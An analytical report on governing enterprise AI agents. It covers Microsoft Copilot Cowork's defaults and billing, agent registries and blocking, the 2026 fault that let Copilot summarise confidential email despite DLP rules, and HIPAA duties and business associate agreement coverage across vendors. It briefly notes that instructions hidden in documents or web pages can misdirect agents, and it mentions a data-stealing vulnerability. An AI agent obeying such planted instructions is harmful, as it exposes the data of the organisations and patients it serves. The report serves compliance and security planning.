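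In March, during the preview, Microsoft had instead turned Cowork on by default for eligible Frontier customers outside the EU and told administrators they did not need to do anything. Those customers had volunteered for early features, so this was different from turning an agent on for every hospital. Still, Microsoft changed the default to off when it began charging for Cowork. It leaves Researcher, Analyst and the basic functions of Copilot in SharePoint on, and these are included in the licence.

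This pattern suggests that price decides an agent's starting state more than risk does. Scout, the forerunner of Autopilot, is the best evidence against that reading. Microsoft offered it as a desktop preview in June. According to Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest* (2026), Scout was off by default, and administrators had to attest that they accepted data flows outside Microsoft 365. Scout also needed a separate licence for billing, but the attestation concerned data. Microsoft can therefore ask for a decision about data before an agent starts, but it did not do so in SharePoint.

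Billing works as an approval step because someone has to act before Cowork runs, but it does not ensure that the right person acts. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains that license administrators can create spending policies, although they cannot set the billing method. In a hospital where billing is already in place, someone who usually assigns software licences could give a ward access to Cowork. Microsoft tells administrators to consider policy, cost and compliance when they review employees' requests, but an administrator can approve a request without consulting anyone responsible for compliance.

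Microsoft has made the step easier for smaller organisations. From 2 November 2026 it enabled usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business licences, which it sells to customers with up to 300 users, including many law firms and clinics. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, reported that the paid services could remain off until an administrator created a spending policy, and that Microsoft would bill nothing before then. An administrator still has to decide whether to turn the services on, but no longer has to set up billing first.

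Small firms often leave such decisions to an outside IT company. Microsoft's head of partner sales told these companies that they could spend less time configuring billing and more time encouraging adoption and increasing customers' consumption. One of them, B&R Business Solutions, told Millward that advising customers on Cowork was a new source of revenue. B&R also sets quotas to limit customers' spending, so its interests are mixed. Still, the company configuring a clinic's agents may earn more when the clinic uses them more.

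ChangePilot reports that the paid agents Cowork, Code and Autopilot will become visible to licensed Copilot users from the end of January 2027, or the end of February for customers on the Deferred track. Employees will not be able to use them unless billing is enabled. Administrators can decide before the change how to handle requests for access. The visibility setting does not affect employees who already have billing enabled, because Microsoft shows them the agents regardless.

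Employees who can see Cowork will probably press harder for its approval. At B&R's customers, some users reached their quota a week into the month and asked repeatedly for more. A hospital that refuses Cowork may get new requests every day, and its IT department may tire of refusing them before the staff stop asking. But the hospital can also learn from these requests which employees want an agent, and offer them something suitable. It learns much less when an employee quietly signs up for a private service.

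### Who may use, build and share agents

Administrators can use Copilot's agent settings to allow agents for all users, no users, or specific users and groups, and the inventory has similar choices for individual agents. A hospital can therefore give Cowork to its finance department before its wards. Once an accountant has Cowork, the accountant's own permissions determine what it can read. If those permissions are too broad, the hospital has to correct them separately.

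Employees can also build simple agents with Agent Builder, which Microsoft includes in the Copilot licence. A ward manager would need no further purchase to make an agent that answers questions from a folder of treatment protocols. Administrators can restrict who builds agents and who shares them with colleagues. This reduces the number of agents that need checking, but does not ensure that the protocols in the folder are current. A mistake matters more when an agent is shared, because nurses on other wards may rely on instructions they have never read.

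In the summer, Microsoft was also due to introduce a way for employees to request agents that their organisation has made unavailable. The process covers only agents built by Microsoft. A lawyer who wants another company's agent has to ask some other way, and might not ask at all if the firm has not provided one.

### The registry

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, includes a registry that lists agents from Microsoft, its partners and the customer. An organisation can connect other platforms, such as Salesforce's and Amazon's, so that their agents appear in the same list with their owners and the tools they use. For a bank with agents in five departments, a single list is an improvement on five separate consoles.

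The registry lists only the agents connected to it. Microsoft (2026) describes new functions for finding agents that run on employees' computers, but a transcription service on a nurse's own phone would probably remain outside the registry. For every connected agent, the registry shows details such as where it was created and who owns it, but it shows what users asked and what the agent did only on some platforms. An agent can also be listed without anyone having reviewed it. A compliance officer can use the registry to decide which agents to examine, but still has to examine them.

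### Blocking and logging

Administrators can block an agent manually or set rules that manage agents automatically. Microsoft's examples are rules that expire inactive agents, flag those without an owner and block risky ones. An agent with its own identity is easier to stop, because the security team can cut off its access without locking out the employee who uses it.

Blocking an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as sending an email. The same function may also remain available elsewhere. A firm that blocks Researcher because it does not want reports compiled from across its files should review Cowork too, since Microsoft advertises it for deep research that combines many sources. Limiting who may use an agent does not remove the risk that instructions hidden in a document it reads will misdirect it.

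At its general release, Cowork's activity appeared in Microsoft's audit log, and legal staff could search its prompts and responses with eDiscovery, the tool for finding records needed in a dispute. Microsoft's tool for managing how long those records are kept was scheduled for six days later, on 22 June. DLP rules, which can block access to sensitive data, were still "coming soon", so a hospital that started on the first day could investigate a mistake afterwards but could not yet use these rules to help prevent it.

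Even a complete log does not show whether an action was right. If Cowork moves a file with the user's approval, the log can record the move and the approval, but someone who knows the case has to judge whether the file belonged in its new location. Such reviews take time, and agents produce more actions for the same number of people to review.

In November, Microsoft also turned on a feature for Frontier customers that classifies work in Cowork and other agent sessions by use case, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default*. This could help a hospital see whether its staff use an agent for rotas or for patient letters. But it also analyses employees' work in a new way, and it too arrived without an administrator asking for it.

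### Spending limits

Administrators can set budgets for the whole tenant, groups and individual users, and can request an alert when spending reaches a chosen level. Microsoft charges one cent per Copilot Credit on its pay-as-you-go plan, so a monthly limit of $10 buys 1,000 credits. The cost of a task depends on the model, the information it retrieves, the tools it uses and how long it runs.

None of these spending limits reflects how sensitive the information is. Summarising one psychiatric report may cost very little, while comparing thousands of harmless product files may use up a department's budget. A limit can stop an agent that runs for far longer than intended, and the accompanying reports show which groups use the agent most. Hospitals should not treat a low limit as a restriction on patient data, because an employee can disclose a great deal without exceeding it.

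Spending policies may also come to cover more than administrators intended. Microsoft plans to let customers use credits to keep Copilot's models running after employees reach the limits of their ordinary licences, with general release due in mid-December 2026. ChangePilot therefore advises administrators to review their spending policies. An organisation that created its policy to try Cowork can also use the review to check whether the option to apply the policy to new services is still on.

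### What Agent 365 adds

Agent 365 combines the registry with logging, security checks and rules for managing agents from different suppliers. Microsoft sells it under separate plans and pricing, so a firm with Copilot licences should check which of these functions it already has before relying on them in a compliance policy. Some of the newest functions are also unfinished. In November, for example, the continuously updated assessment of agent risk was still in preview.

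According to Microsoft, organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May 2026. The total does not show how many are in use, how many work in hospitals or banks, or how many a person has examined. Some may have been registered automatically, since connecting a platform adds its agents to the registry. Microsoft says that having so many agents raises the question of who owns each one.

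KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio receives its own identity and that customers cannot opt out. This probably helps compliance departments, which would otherwise have to persuade each person who builds an agent to register it. The identity allows the organisation to distinguish the agent from its maker and to withdraw its access, but someone still has to decide what access the agent should have.

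## The 2026 fault that let Copilot summarise confidential email

Administrators' restrictions on Copilot work only if Microsoft's software applies them. In January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails that their rules should have blocked it from using. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Unlike a change of default, it affected organisations that had already correctly restricted what Copilot could use.

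### How a label and a rule keep email out of Copilot

A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" does not stop Copilot from using an email unless the label also encrypts it. Otherwise, an administrator has to write a DLP rule that blocks Copilot from processing content with that label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that rollouts fail at this point because a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no rule refers to that label.

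The rule limits what Copilot can use in its answer but doesn't change who can open a message. According to Microsoft, labelled items can still appear among the answer's citations, so the user may learn that a message exists and open it.

Tony Redmond tested such a rule in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). He labelled a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as Confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule worked as it should, but Redmond ran the test after Microsoft had repaired his tenant.

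The control was still new for email. Microsoft planned to roll it out between June and September 2025, according to a company notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025). The control also requires a higher-tier Microsoft licence or an add-on, so some organisations with Copilot could not use it.

### From the first reports to the fix

Microsoft says customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026. It published an advisory on 3 February, blaming a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected.

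Microsoft began the repair quickly but took weeks to finish it. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified the cause and started deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault. On 18 February Microsoft was contacting some affected users, and on 19 February it was still monitoring the patch's rollout to the remaining systems. It expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. The last customers may therefore have waited almost five weeks from the first report for the patch.

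Microsoft's advisory first described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which could have meant only that the summaries were bad. The Stack found that the advisory went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer covered it two weeks later. A later version of the advisory, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, mentioned the confidential label.

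It is also unclear when the fault began. 21 January may be the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaint. Redmond wanted to know whether the error had always existed or a later change had introduced it. If it had always existed, Copilot could have been using labelled sent mail since the control reached customers in the summer of 2025.

### Who saw what

Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations, users or messages the fault affected. Redmond puts the number of paid Copilot seats then at 15 million, but that figure is little help in estimating the scale, because the fault made a difference only under certain conditions. The organisation had to have a rule telling Copilot to leave labelled email alone, and a user had to label a message and then ask Copilot something that led it to that message.

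Microsoft said in a statement to ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. Copilot could return content from emails that the user had written and kept in their own Drafts or Sent Items in desktop Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumed that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the same threads, but the user would normally have received those.

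Microsoft's account fits the way Copilot works. The NHS's *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide* explains that Copilot is not available in shared or delegate mailboxes, so a secretary who manages a consultant's mailbox could not have used it to search the consultant's sent mail.

No published account identifies anyone who read an email they could not already open. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an OECD entry marked as AI-generated, overstates the documented harm by referring to "unauthorized access" and privacy breaches.

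Microsoft did not respond when The Stack asked whether data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them. Its later statement covers who had access, but not where Copilot processed the text. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". This is true only in that the rules were still in place, since Copilot was not applying them.

A summary can also reach people who didn't receive the original email. Suppose a manager labels a draft dismissal letter as Confidential and later asks Copilot for a team update to send to colleagues. If the update mentions the dismissal and the manager doesn't notice, the colleagues will find out. Nobody has reported such a case, but an organisation might write a rule to prevent one.

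### The response of the National Health Service

The advisory also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff in England. According to UNB's *Copilot error*, the NHS said that no patient information had been exposed and that drafts and sent emails remained visible only to their creators. This matches Microsoft's account of who could see the messages, but it doesn't establish whether Copilot processed any messages about patients.

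The fault may have let Copilot summarise email containing patient data. The NHS's *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (February 2026) allows staff to use Copilot for clinical administration involving sensitive information. The amount may be small, since NHS England, in its guidance on Microsoft 365 Copilot, notes that Microsoft 365 is not a clinical system and does not expect Copilot to use extensive patient data.

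The same policy encouraged staff to rely on labels by telling them that Copilot could access everything they had permission to view except documents labelled "Official Sensitive". The readiness guide described a similar exclusion and required organisations to adopt the labels before they bought Copilot licences. Neither document names the control that enforces the exclusion, so it is unclear whether the fault caused it to fail.

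Responsibility for the control was also divided. Under the policy, NHS England is responsible for how the shared service is configured, and each organisation is responsible for the data it enters. Accenture processes the data for them, with Microsoft as its subprocessor. A hospital that wanted to know whether Copilot had used its staff's sent mail would probably have needed help from NHS England, Accenture or Microsoft.

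The NHS expanded its use of Copilot despite the fault. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that NHS England would roll it out to 505,000 clinicians and support staff, after a trial with 30,000.

### Why processing can matter when nobody else sees the message

A law firm might promise a client that no AI tool will process papers about a planned takeover, then label every email on the matter and set a rule to block Copilot from processing them. If a partner asked Copilot in late January to summarise the week's work, the fault could let it include the takeover in the summary. The partner wrote those emails and would learn nothing new, but the firm would still have broken its promise and might have to tell the client.

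Some health bodies also restrict what an AI tool may process, regardless of who sees the result. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* told staff not to enter patient or confidential information into Copilot Chat, even though it was the approved tool. A US hospital would have to apply HIPAA's test for a breach.

The summary is also a new record. Microsoft lets customers search Copilot's responses through eDiscovery and set how long to keep them. The user's Copilot history may therefore hold a partial copy of a confidential email, with a different deletion date from the original. For most messages this does little harm, but a law firm may have to search for the copy.

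Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, told The Stack that the fault was a "terminal failure" of customers' control over their data. That is too strong, since no outsider is known to have read the emails, and Amazon competes with Microsoft. But Mylonas is right that applying a label does not fulfil an organisation's duty of care if the label's protection depends on the supplier's latest code.

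### Why other controls would not have helped

Organisations can use several controls to keep Copilot away from confidential content, but most of them don't cover a user's own sent mail.

An encrypted email gives each reader particular rights, and Copilot can use the text only if the user has the right to copy it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. The person who encrypts a message always keeps that right, so Copilot can show its contents to them. Double Key Encryption keeps Copilot out because Microsoft cannot decrypt the content without a second key, which the customer holds.

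Restricted Content Discovery hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft recommends using it alongside the DLP rule and says it is available to every tenant with Copilot licences. *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes another option, a label setting that stops Office programs from sending a file's content for analysis. Administrators can configure the setting only through PowerShell, and it also disables functions such as text prediction.

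| Control | What it restricts | Would it keep a user's own sent email out of Copilot Chat? |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rule for Copilot | Labelled files and emails | Yes, but it failed during the fault |
| Encryption without the EXTRACT right | Encrypted content, for everyone except its author | No |
| Double Key Encryption | Content encrypted with a second key held by the customer | Yes |
| Label setting for Office programs | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | No |
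| Restricted Content Discovery | SharePoint sites | No |

A hospital can protect a sensitive file with both a DLP rule and a restricted site, so the file stays protected if one fails. For ordinary sent mail, the DLP rule was usually the only protection.

### Gaps that Microsoft documents

CW1226324 was a fault because Copilot did something Microsoft had said the rule would prevent. Other gaps are part of the design, and administrators can read about them in the documentation. In April 2026, Microsoft listed calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025 as outside the rule's coverage. DLP also cannot scan files that users upload directly into a prompt. During the 2025 preview, Microsoft warned that the rule would not block a labelled attachment if the email lacked a matching label.

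Microsoft has closed some of these gaps. It announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that the rule would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations, including a user's own computer. Before the rollout began in April, the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, has a documented gap that could expose more than the fault did. Microsoft says the agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of others in the channel, so it may summarise a file for people who cannot open it. DLP rules cannot stop the agent from using labelled files, and it does not support information barriers, which a bank might use to separate its deal advisers from its traders. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent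 off.

### Whether a careful administrator could have noticed

An administrator who checked the settings during the fault would have found nothing wrong, because the label existed and the rule that referred to it was on. The NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for information governance staff, makes organisations responsible for monitoring their own privacy settings, but monitoring them would not have revealed this fault.

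Alerts would probably not have helped either. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) found that the first preview had no alerts or audit records, which made it very hard to tell when a rule had blocked something. Microsoft later added alerts, but these depend on the software finding a match, so there may be no alert if Copilot fails to apply the rule. Microsoft's audit records also omit the text of prompts and responses, so an investigator would have had to search for that separately.

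Testing what Copilot returned could still reveal the fault. Some customers noticed it, perhaps because a user saw a summary that Copilot should not have produced. Redmond writes about these controls for a living, but he did not notice the fault in his own tenant until a reader pointed it out.

Bertram's Project Bunny test would have caught the fault if run at the right time and in the right folder. Bertram recommends asking Copilot the same question before and after turning on a rule, but a single test would miss a fault that arrived in a later update. If a tester sends a labelled email to a colleague and only the colleague asks Copilot about it, they are testing the inbox, where the rule seems to have worked. The sender has to ask as well, to test the sent folder. A hospital could repeat both checks every week in a few minutes. Redmond reasonably thought that Microsoft should have tested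 such an obvious folder before release.

Later in the year, Redmond found another case where the reported status didn't match the actual effect. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (2026) describes new DLP policies that took days to work even though Microsoft's portal showed synchronisation as complete. The policies did eventually work, but in the meantime an administrator who relied on the portal would have believed the blocks were already active.

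### No public explanation

Redmond called on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report, but it does not appear to have done so. No regulatory action over the fault has come to light, although The Stack spoke to regulators who were interested in whether information had crossed internal boundaries. Without a report, customers cannot tell how far back to search for affected summaries.

Microsoft gave a fuller explanation of a separate fault, which it had largely fixed by 3 February. It attributed this fault to a configuration change intended to improve performance, and warned that automatic labelling might not have worked as expected (Microsoft, 2026). A labelling failure could also weaken a DLP rule, because the rule cannot act on a missing label.

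Copilot is not known to have ignored an established DLP rule in the same way again in 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a different kind of vulnerability, which could have let an attacker steal data after a single click.

Microsoft has since improved the message that users see when a rule takes effect. Organisations can now link that message to their own guidance, according to Redmond's *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026). Microsoft also plans a control to keep sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers even if they are unlabelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027, about seven months after Cowork's general release.

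## HIPAA and AI products that ship with features switched off

After the fault that let Copilot summarise labelled email, a US hospital would have had to work out whether the summaries broke the law. HIPAA governs what hospitals, clinics, insurers and their suppliers do with protected health information (PHI), which is health information about an identifiable person. It has no provisions on updates, default settings or AI agents, so a feature that is on by default is not in itself a violation. The hospital violates HIPAA if it neglects a duty the feature triggers or lets the feature use or disclose PHI in a way the law doesn't permit.

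Some AI companies sell health care versions of their products with many of the features their HIPAA contract doesn't cover switched off by default. This makes the contract easier to follow, but the hospital still has most of its own duties.

### What a hospital must do when its software changes

HIPAA's Security Rule protects PHI in electronic form. The duties that matter most for an update are in 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1), which requires a hospital to analyse the risks to its electronic PHI accurately and thoroughly, then reduce them to a reasonable level (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*).

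That duty continues after the purchase. Section 164.308(a)(8) requires the hospital to evaluate its safeguards periodically and in response to "environmental or operational changes" that affect the security of PHI. The regulation doesn't define such a change, but an agent that can search a whole mailbox probably counts as one, even if nobody at the hospital asked for it, because the test is whether the change affects security, not who made it.

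The regulation sets no deadline for the evaluation and doesn't require the hospital to finish it before the change takes effect. A hospital that had 15 days' notice of a feature and took 40 days to review it hasn't necessarily broken this provision. But its general duty to protect PHI against reasonably anticipated threats still applies during the 25 days when the feature is live and the review is unfinished. If the hospital could have switched the feature off for that period, it may struggle to explain why it didn't.

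HIPAA's access provision, section 164.312(a)(1), requires hospitals to limit access to the people and "software programs" to which they have granted rights. An agent that works under a secretary's account complicates this, because the hospital granted the rights to the secretary. The hospital could decide that the agent may use them too, but someone should make and record that decision. Hospitals must also give each user a unique identity for tracking, which is simpler for an agent such as Autopilot that has its own identity.

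Under section 164.312(b), the hospital must record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI. A product that keeps a log does the recording, but someone at the hospital still has to read the log.

The Security Rule lets a hospital consider its size, its technical capabilities, the cost of a safeguard and the seriousness of the risk. It also makes some measures "addressable", meaning a hospital may use a suitable alternative if it documents why the measure is unreasonable for it. Risk analysis is required, so even a clinic with two doctors must do one, though its analysis of a new agent might be only a page long.

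HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs when an organisation may use or disclose PHI, and also how much. Under 45 CFR 164.502(b), a hospital must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum PHI necessary for the purpose. Disclosures to a doctor for treatment are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover everything a hospital does internally. If a secretary asks an agent for one patient's phone number and the agent reads 400 messages to find it, the hospital should be able to explain why the agent had access to the whole mailbox. It is arguable whether an automated search "uses" every message it scans. It is easier to establish what the agent sends to another company, and that usually matters more.

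### The contract and the companies behind the supplier

A hospital may let a supplier handle PHI only under a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract in which the supplier agrees to protect the information. Under section 164.314(a), the BAA must require the supplier to follow the Security Rule, have any subcontractor that handles PHI agree to the same requirements, and report security incidents, including breaches.

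The hospital doesn't need its own contract with the subcontractor. When Microsoft uses Anthropic as a subprocessor, for example, Microsoft has to obtain Anthropic's commitments for any PHI that Claude handles. This is an advantage of an agent from an existing supplier, because the supplier has to do work that a small clinic could hardly do itself.

The arrangement covers only companies that work for the supplier. If the hospital connects an agent to another company's service and that company handles PHI on the hospital's behalf, the hospital needs a BAA with that company. Under 2016 cloud computing guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a hospital violates HIPAA if it has a cloud company store or process PHI without a BAA.

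### When a mistake becomes a breach

A hospital can violate HIPAA without having to notify patients. For example, a hospital that never analysed the risks of an agent has violated the Security Rule, but if no records were exposed, it does not have to notify anyone.

Notification depends on the definition of a breach in 45 CFR 164.402. The law presumes a breach whenever someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses PHI in a way the Privacy Rule does not permit, unless the hospital rebuts that presumption. The duty to notify does not apply to data encrypted to HHS's standard, but this exception rarely helps with an agent because it needs readable text to work.

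The definition has three exceptions:

- A staff member, or someone else acting under the organisation's authority, accesses PHI unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and the information goes no further improperly.
- A person authorised to access PHI inadvertently discloses it to another authorised person at the same organisation, and again it goes no further improperly.
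- The organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information, as when a nurse hands a patient the wrong discharge papers and takes them back at once.

The first two exceptions describe mistakes by people. If an agent opens the wrong patient's file while carrying out a secretary's instruction, the hospital could argue that the secretary opened it through a tool. That argument seems reasonable for a single task, but less so for an agent that has been working toward a goal for two weeks without a prompt.

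If no exception applies, the hospital can still avoid notification by showing a low probability that the PHI was compromised. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the PHI, including the identifiers in it and the likelihood that someone could work out whose it is
- who used the PHI or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

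A hospital that can't show this must notify the patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must also notify HHS within the same period. For smaller breaches, it can report to HHS once a year.

If Microsoft's account of the Copilot fault is accurate, a US hospital would probably have found no breach. Copilot processed a user's own email under an existing contract and showed the summary to the same user. It did not apply the hospital's DLP rule, but not every departure from internal policy is an impermissible use under HIPAA. The finding could have been different if the user had then sent the summary to someone with no right to the information.

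### The delayed revision of the Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. Hospitals would have to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how PHI moves through it, and update both at least once a year and after relevant changes. Suppliers would have to verify their safeguards in writing every year. Most measures that are now addressable would become mandatory. The inventory would make it harder to overlook an agent that came with an update, but someone would still have to notice the agent to list it.

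When it explained the proposal, HHS also said it expected a risk analysis to consider how much PHI an AI tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. These are sensible questions to ask about an agent, but HHS was describing AI tools in general and did not propose separate rules for software that acts on its own.

None of these changes is in force, and the existing rule still applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the planned date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out that such dates are planning estimates, not binding deadlines.

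Changes to the Privacy Rule were expected before the final Security Rule. In July, Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) gave August 2026 as their expected date, so a hospital should check the Privacy Rule's current text before relying on an older summary.

Hospitals therefore have to apply general rules to agents. Prakash and colleagues list some evidence an auditor might want, such as a record of each tool the agent used and proof that the hospital withdrew the agent's access when it was no longer needed.

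### Which features the contracts cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer a business associate agreement (BAA) that covers some of their AI features and not others. They often revise their lists of covered features, so the date of each list matters.

| Product | Date of terms | What starts off | Web search | Connections to other services | Agents and Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
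| ChatGPT regulated workspace | January 2026 | Features outside the included list | Included, using OpenAI's own index | Included | ChatGPT Agent and Codex excluded |
| ChatGPT regulated workspace | June 2026 | Features outside the BAA | Covered, using OpenAI's own index | Covered | Workspace Agents covered; Codex on a user's computer covered on request |
| Claude Enterprise with both HIPAA settings applied | October 2026 | Cowork, connectors, Skills and Claude in Chrome, among others | Covered | Not covered | Claude Cowork covered on a user's computer, unavailable in the cloud |
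| Google Workspace with Gemini | June 2025 | Not given in Google's HIPAA guide | Not listed separately | Other companies' apps not covered | Agents not listed separately |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | April 2026 (web search: December 2025) | Varies by feature | Not covered | Not listed separately | Neither Copilot Cowork nor Claude named in the list |

### OpenAI's regulated workspace

OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for hospitals and a similar "regulated workspace" for other customers. It turns off features that do not support HIPAA compliance, according to its *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (January 2026). Web search remains available, but it uses OpenAI's own index instead of the live web.

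ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and act in other systems, was among the excluded features. OpenAI warned that the agent could expose sensitive data, misuse a user's credentials or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. An administrator may turn it on for selected groups, but only for work that involves no PHI. That condition is easier to enforce in a hospital's marketing department than on a ward, where a nurse might use the agent to order supplies and then to look up a patient's insurer.

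OpenAI can add features to the workspace by updating its list. By June, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Healthcare and Regulated Workspace functionality*, the BAA covered a product called Workspace Agents, which had not been on the January list. Neither document specifies whether newly added features start on or off. A hospital that approved the workspace in January may therefore have found an agent in it by the summer, covered by the BAA but not by the hospital's risk analysis. OpenAI's default keeps features off until the BAA covers them, which may be before the hospital has reviewed them.

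### Anthropic's HIPAA-ready plan

Anthropic requires more steps. According to its *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, one person, the organisation's Primary Owner, has to accept the BAA and enable HIPAA. Nobody can reverse this in the settings, and the standard agreement isn't negotiable. Accepting it requires no sales call or signature, so a hospital could complete the legal step in minutes, though Anthropic tells the owner to review the BAA and an implementation guide first.

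Enabling HIPAA covers ordinary chat but not Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent (a separate product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork). The owner must apply a second setting to cover Claude Cowork. Until then, staff can use it if it is on, but the BAA doesn't cover it. An administrator who sees the checkmark confirming that HIPAA is enabled could easily assume that it applies to everything on the screen.

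With the second setting applied, the BAA covers Claude Cowork on a user's own computer, and the cloud version becomes unavailable. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists the status of each feature. Connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive stay off until an owner turns each one on, and even then the BAA does not cover them. The same applies to Claude in Chrome.

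Some features outside the BAA are available even if no owner has turned them on. These include local MCP servers, connections to other tools that a user sets up on their own computer. Anthropic tells owners to instruct staff to keep PHI out of them. An administrator can also block them, but has to know they are there.

Conversely, the BAA covers a mode in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works with fewer approvals from the user. This mode is available unless an administrator blocks it. Anthropic explains that "covered" means only that the BAA applies, and that each organisation must decide whether to allow the feature. A hospital analyst could use this mode on patient records without breaching the BAA, but the hospital might well conclude from its risk analysis that nobody should use it this way.

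Once the hospital turns on the relevant interface, it can read records of the agent's sessions for up to 30 days. A compliance officer who reviews activity every quarter would miss about two thirds of it unless the hospital exported the records. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for exported data.

Small clinics may not be able to use any of this. Among Anthropic's subscription plans, only Enterprise lets a customer enable HIPAA, and the second setting requires an Anthropic account team. Staff at a clinic on the Team plan must therefore keep PHI out of it. Anthropic also offers a BAA for its API, which lets other programs use Claude, but a clinic would need software built on the API.

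### Google Workspace with Gemini

Google relies more on the contract than on switches. In its HIPAA guide for Workspace, Google (2025) tells customers to treat any update to its core services as off limits for PHI unless Google expressly adds it to the BAA's list. A new feature might therefore appear and work in a clinic's mail program even though the clinic is not allowed to use it with patient data. The clinic has to turn the feature off or make sure staff know about the restriction.

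The BAA covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant, inside the office programs. Google confirms that in Gmail this includes drafting, suggested replies and the side panel. It does not include add-ons from other companies. Google permits PHI in the separate Gemini app when the clinic provides it as a core Workspace service, but not when staff use it as an "Additional Product". The app can look the same in both cases, but a receptionist could lawfully paste in a patient's letter only in the first.

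The guide explains how to limit access to Gemini but does not state whether Gemini is on by default. According to a Google help page from February 2026, Workspace plans include the Gemini app, NotebookLM (a research tool) and Gemini in Gmail and Docs. A clinic can therefore have these tools without buying them separately, and should check its settings rather than assume they are off.

The plan can include products that the BAA doesn't cover. Google's *HIPAA-lain noudattamista tukevat palvelut* (2024), the Finnish version of its list of covered services, didn't include NotebookLM, and neither did the June 2025 guide. Google may have added it since. BloomText, which sells a competing product, reports in *Is Google Workspace HIPAA Compliant?* that the list explicitly excludes Gemini in Chrome.

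Google's BAA (2021) gives customers some stability by requiring the company to give 12 months' notice before it removes a covered service, though it can add one just by notifying customers. The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for using the services in compliance with HIPAA.

### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's business associate agreement (BAA) comes automatically with its Data Protection Addendum (DPA) for customers subject to HIPAA. Microsoft's document *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat among the covered services. Because the agreement is automatic, a hospital can't forget to sign it, but it can also start using these services without anyone there reading the exceptions.

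Web search is the most important exception. When Copilot looks something up, it turns the user's prompt into a short query, removes the identity of the user and the organisation, and sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft states that neither the DPA nor the BAA covers these queries. In July 2026, Microsoft was still applying its general services agreement to them.

The risk depends on which words Copilot puts in its web queries. Suppose a doctor asks whether a named patient who takes warfarin can have a particular antifungal drug. A query that contains only the two drug names identifies nobody, but one that includes the patient's name, or a rare diagnosis and a small town, could send PHI outside the BAA. The hospital can't find out what Copilot will send by reading the contract, so it should either run tests and check the queries in Microsoft's logs, or restrict web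 search for staff who handle PHI.

It is less certain that the BAA covers Claude in Copilot. It probably does, because Microsoft provides the BAA through the DPA and applies the DPA to Claude. But Microsoft does not name Claude or Copilot Cowork in its list of covered services, or mention HIPAA in its instructions for turning Claude on. It also advises customers to check the terms of each agent they use. A hospital that wants to use Copilot Cowork with patient records should ask Microsoft to confirm the coverage in writing.

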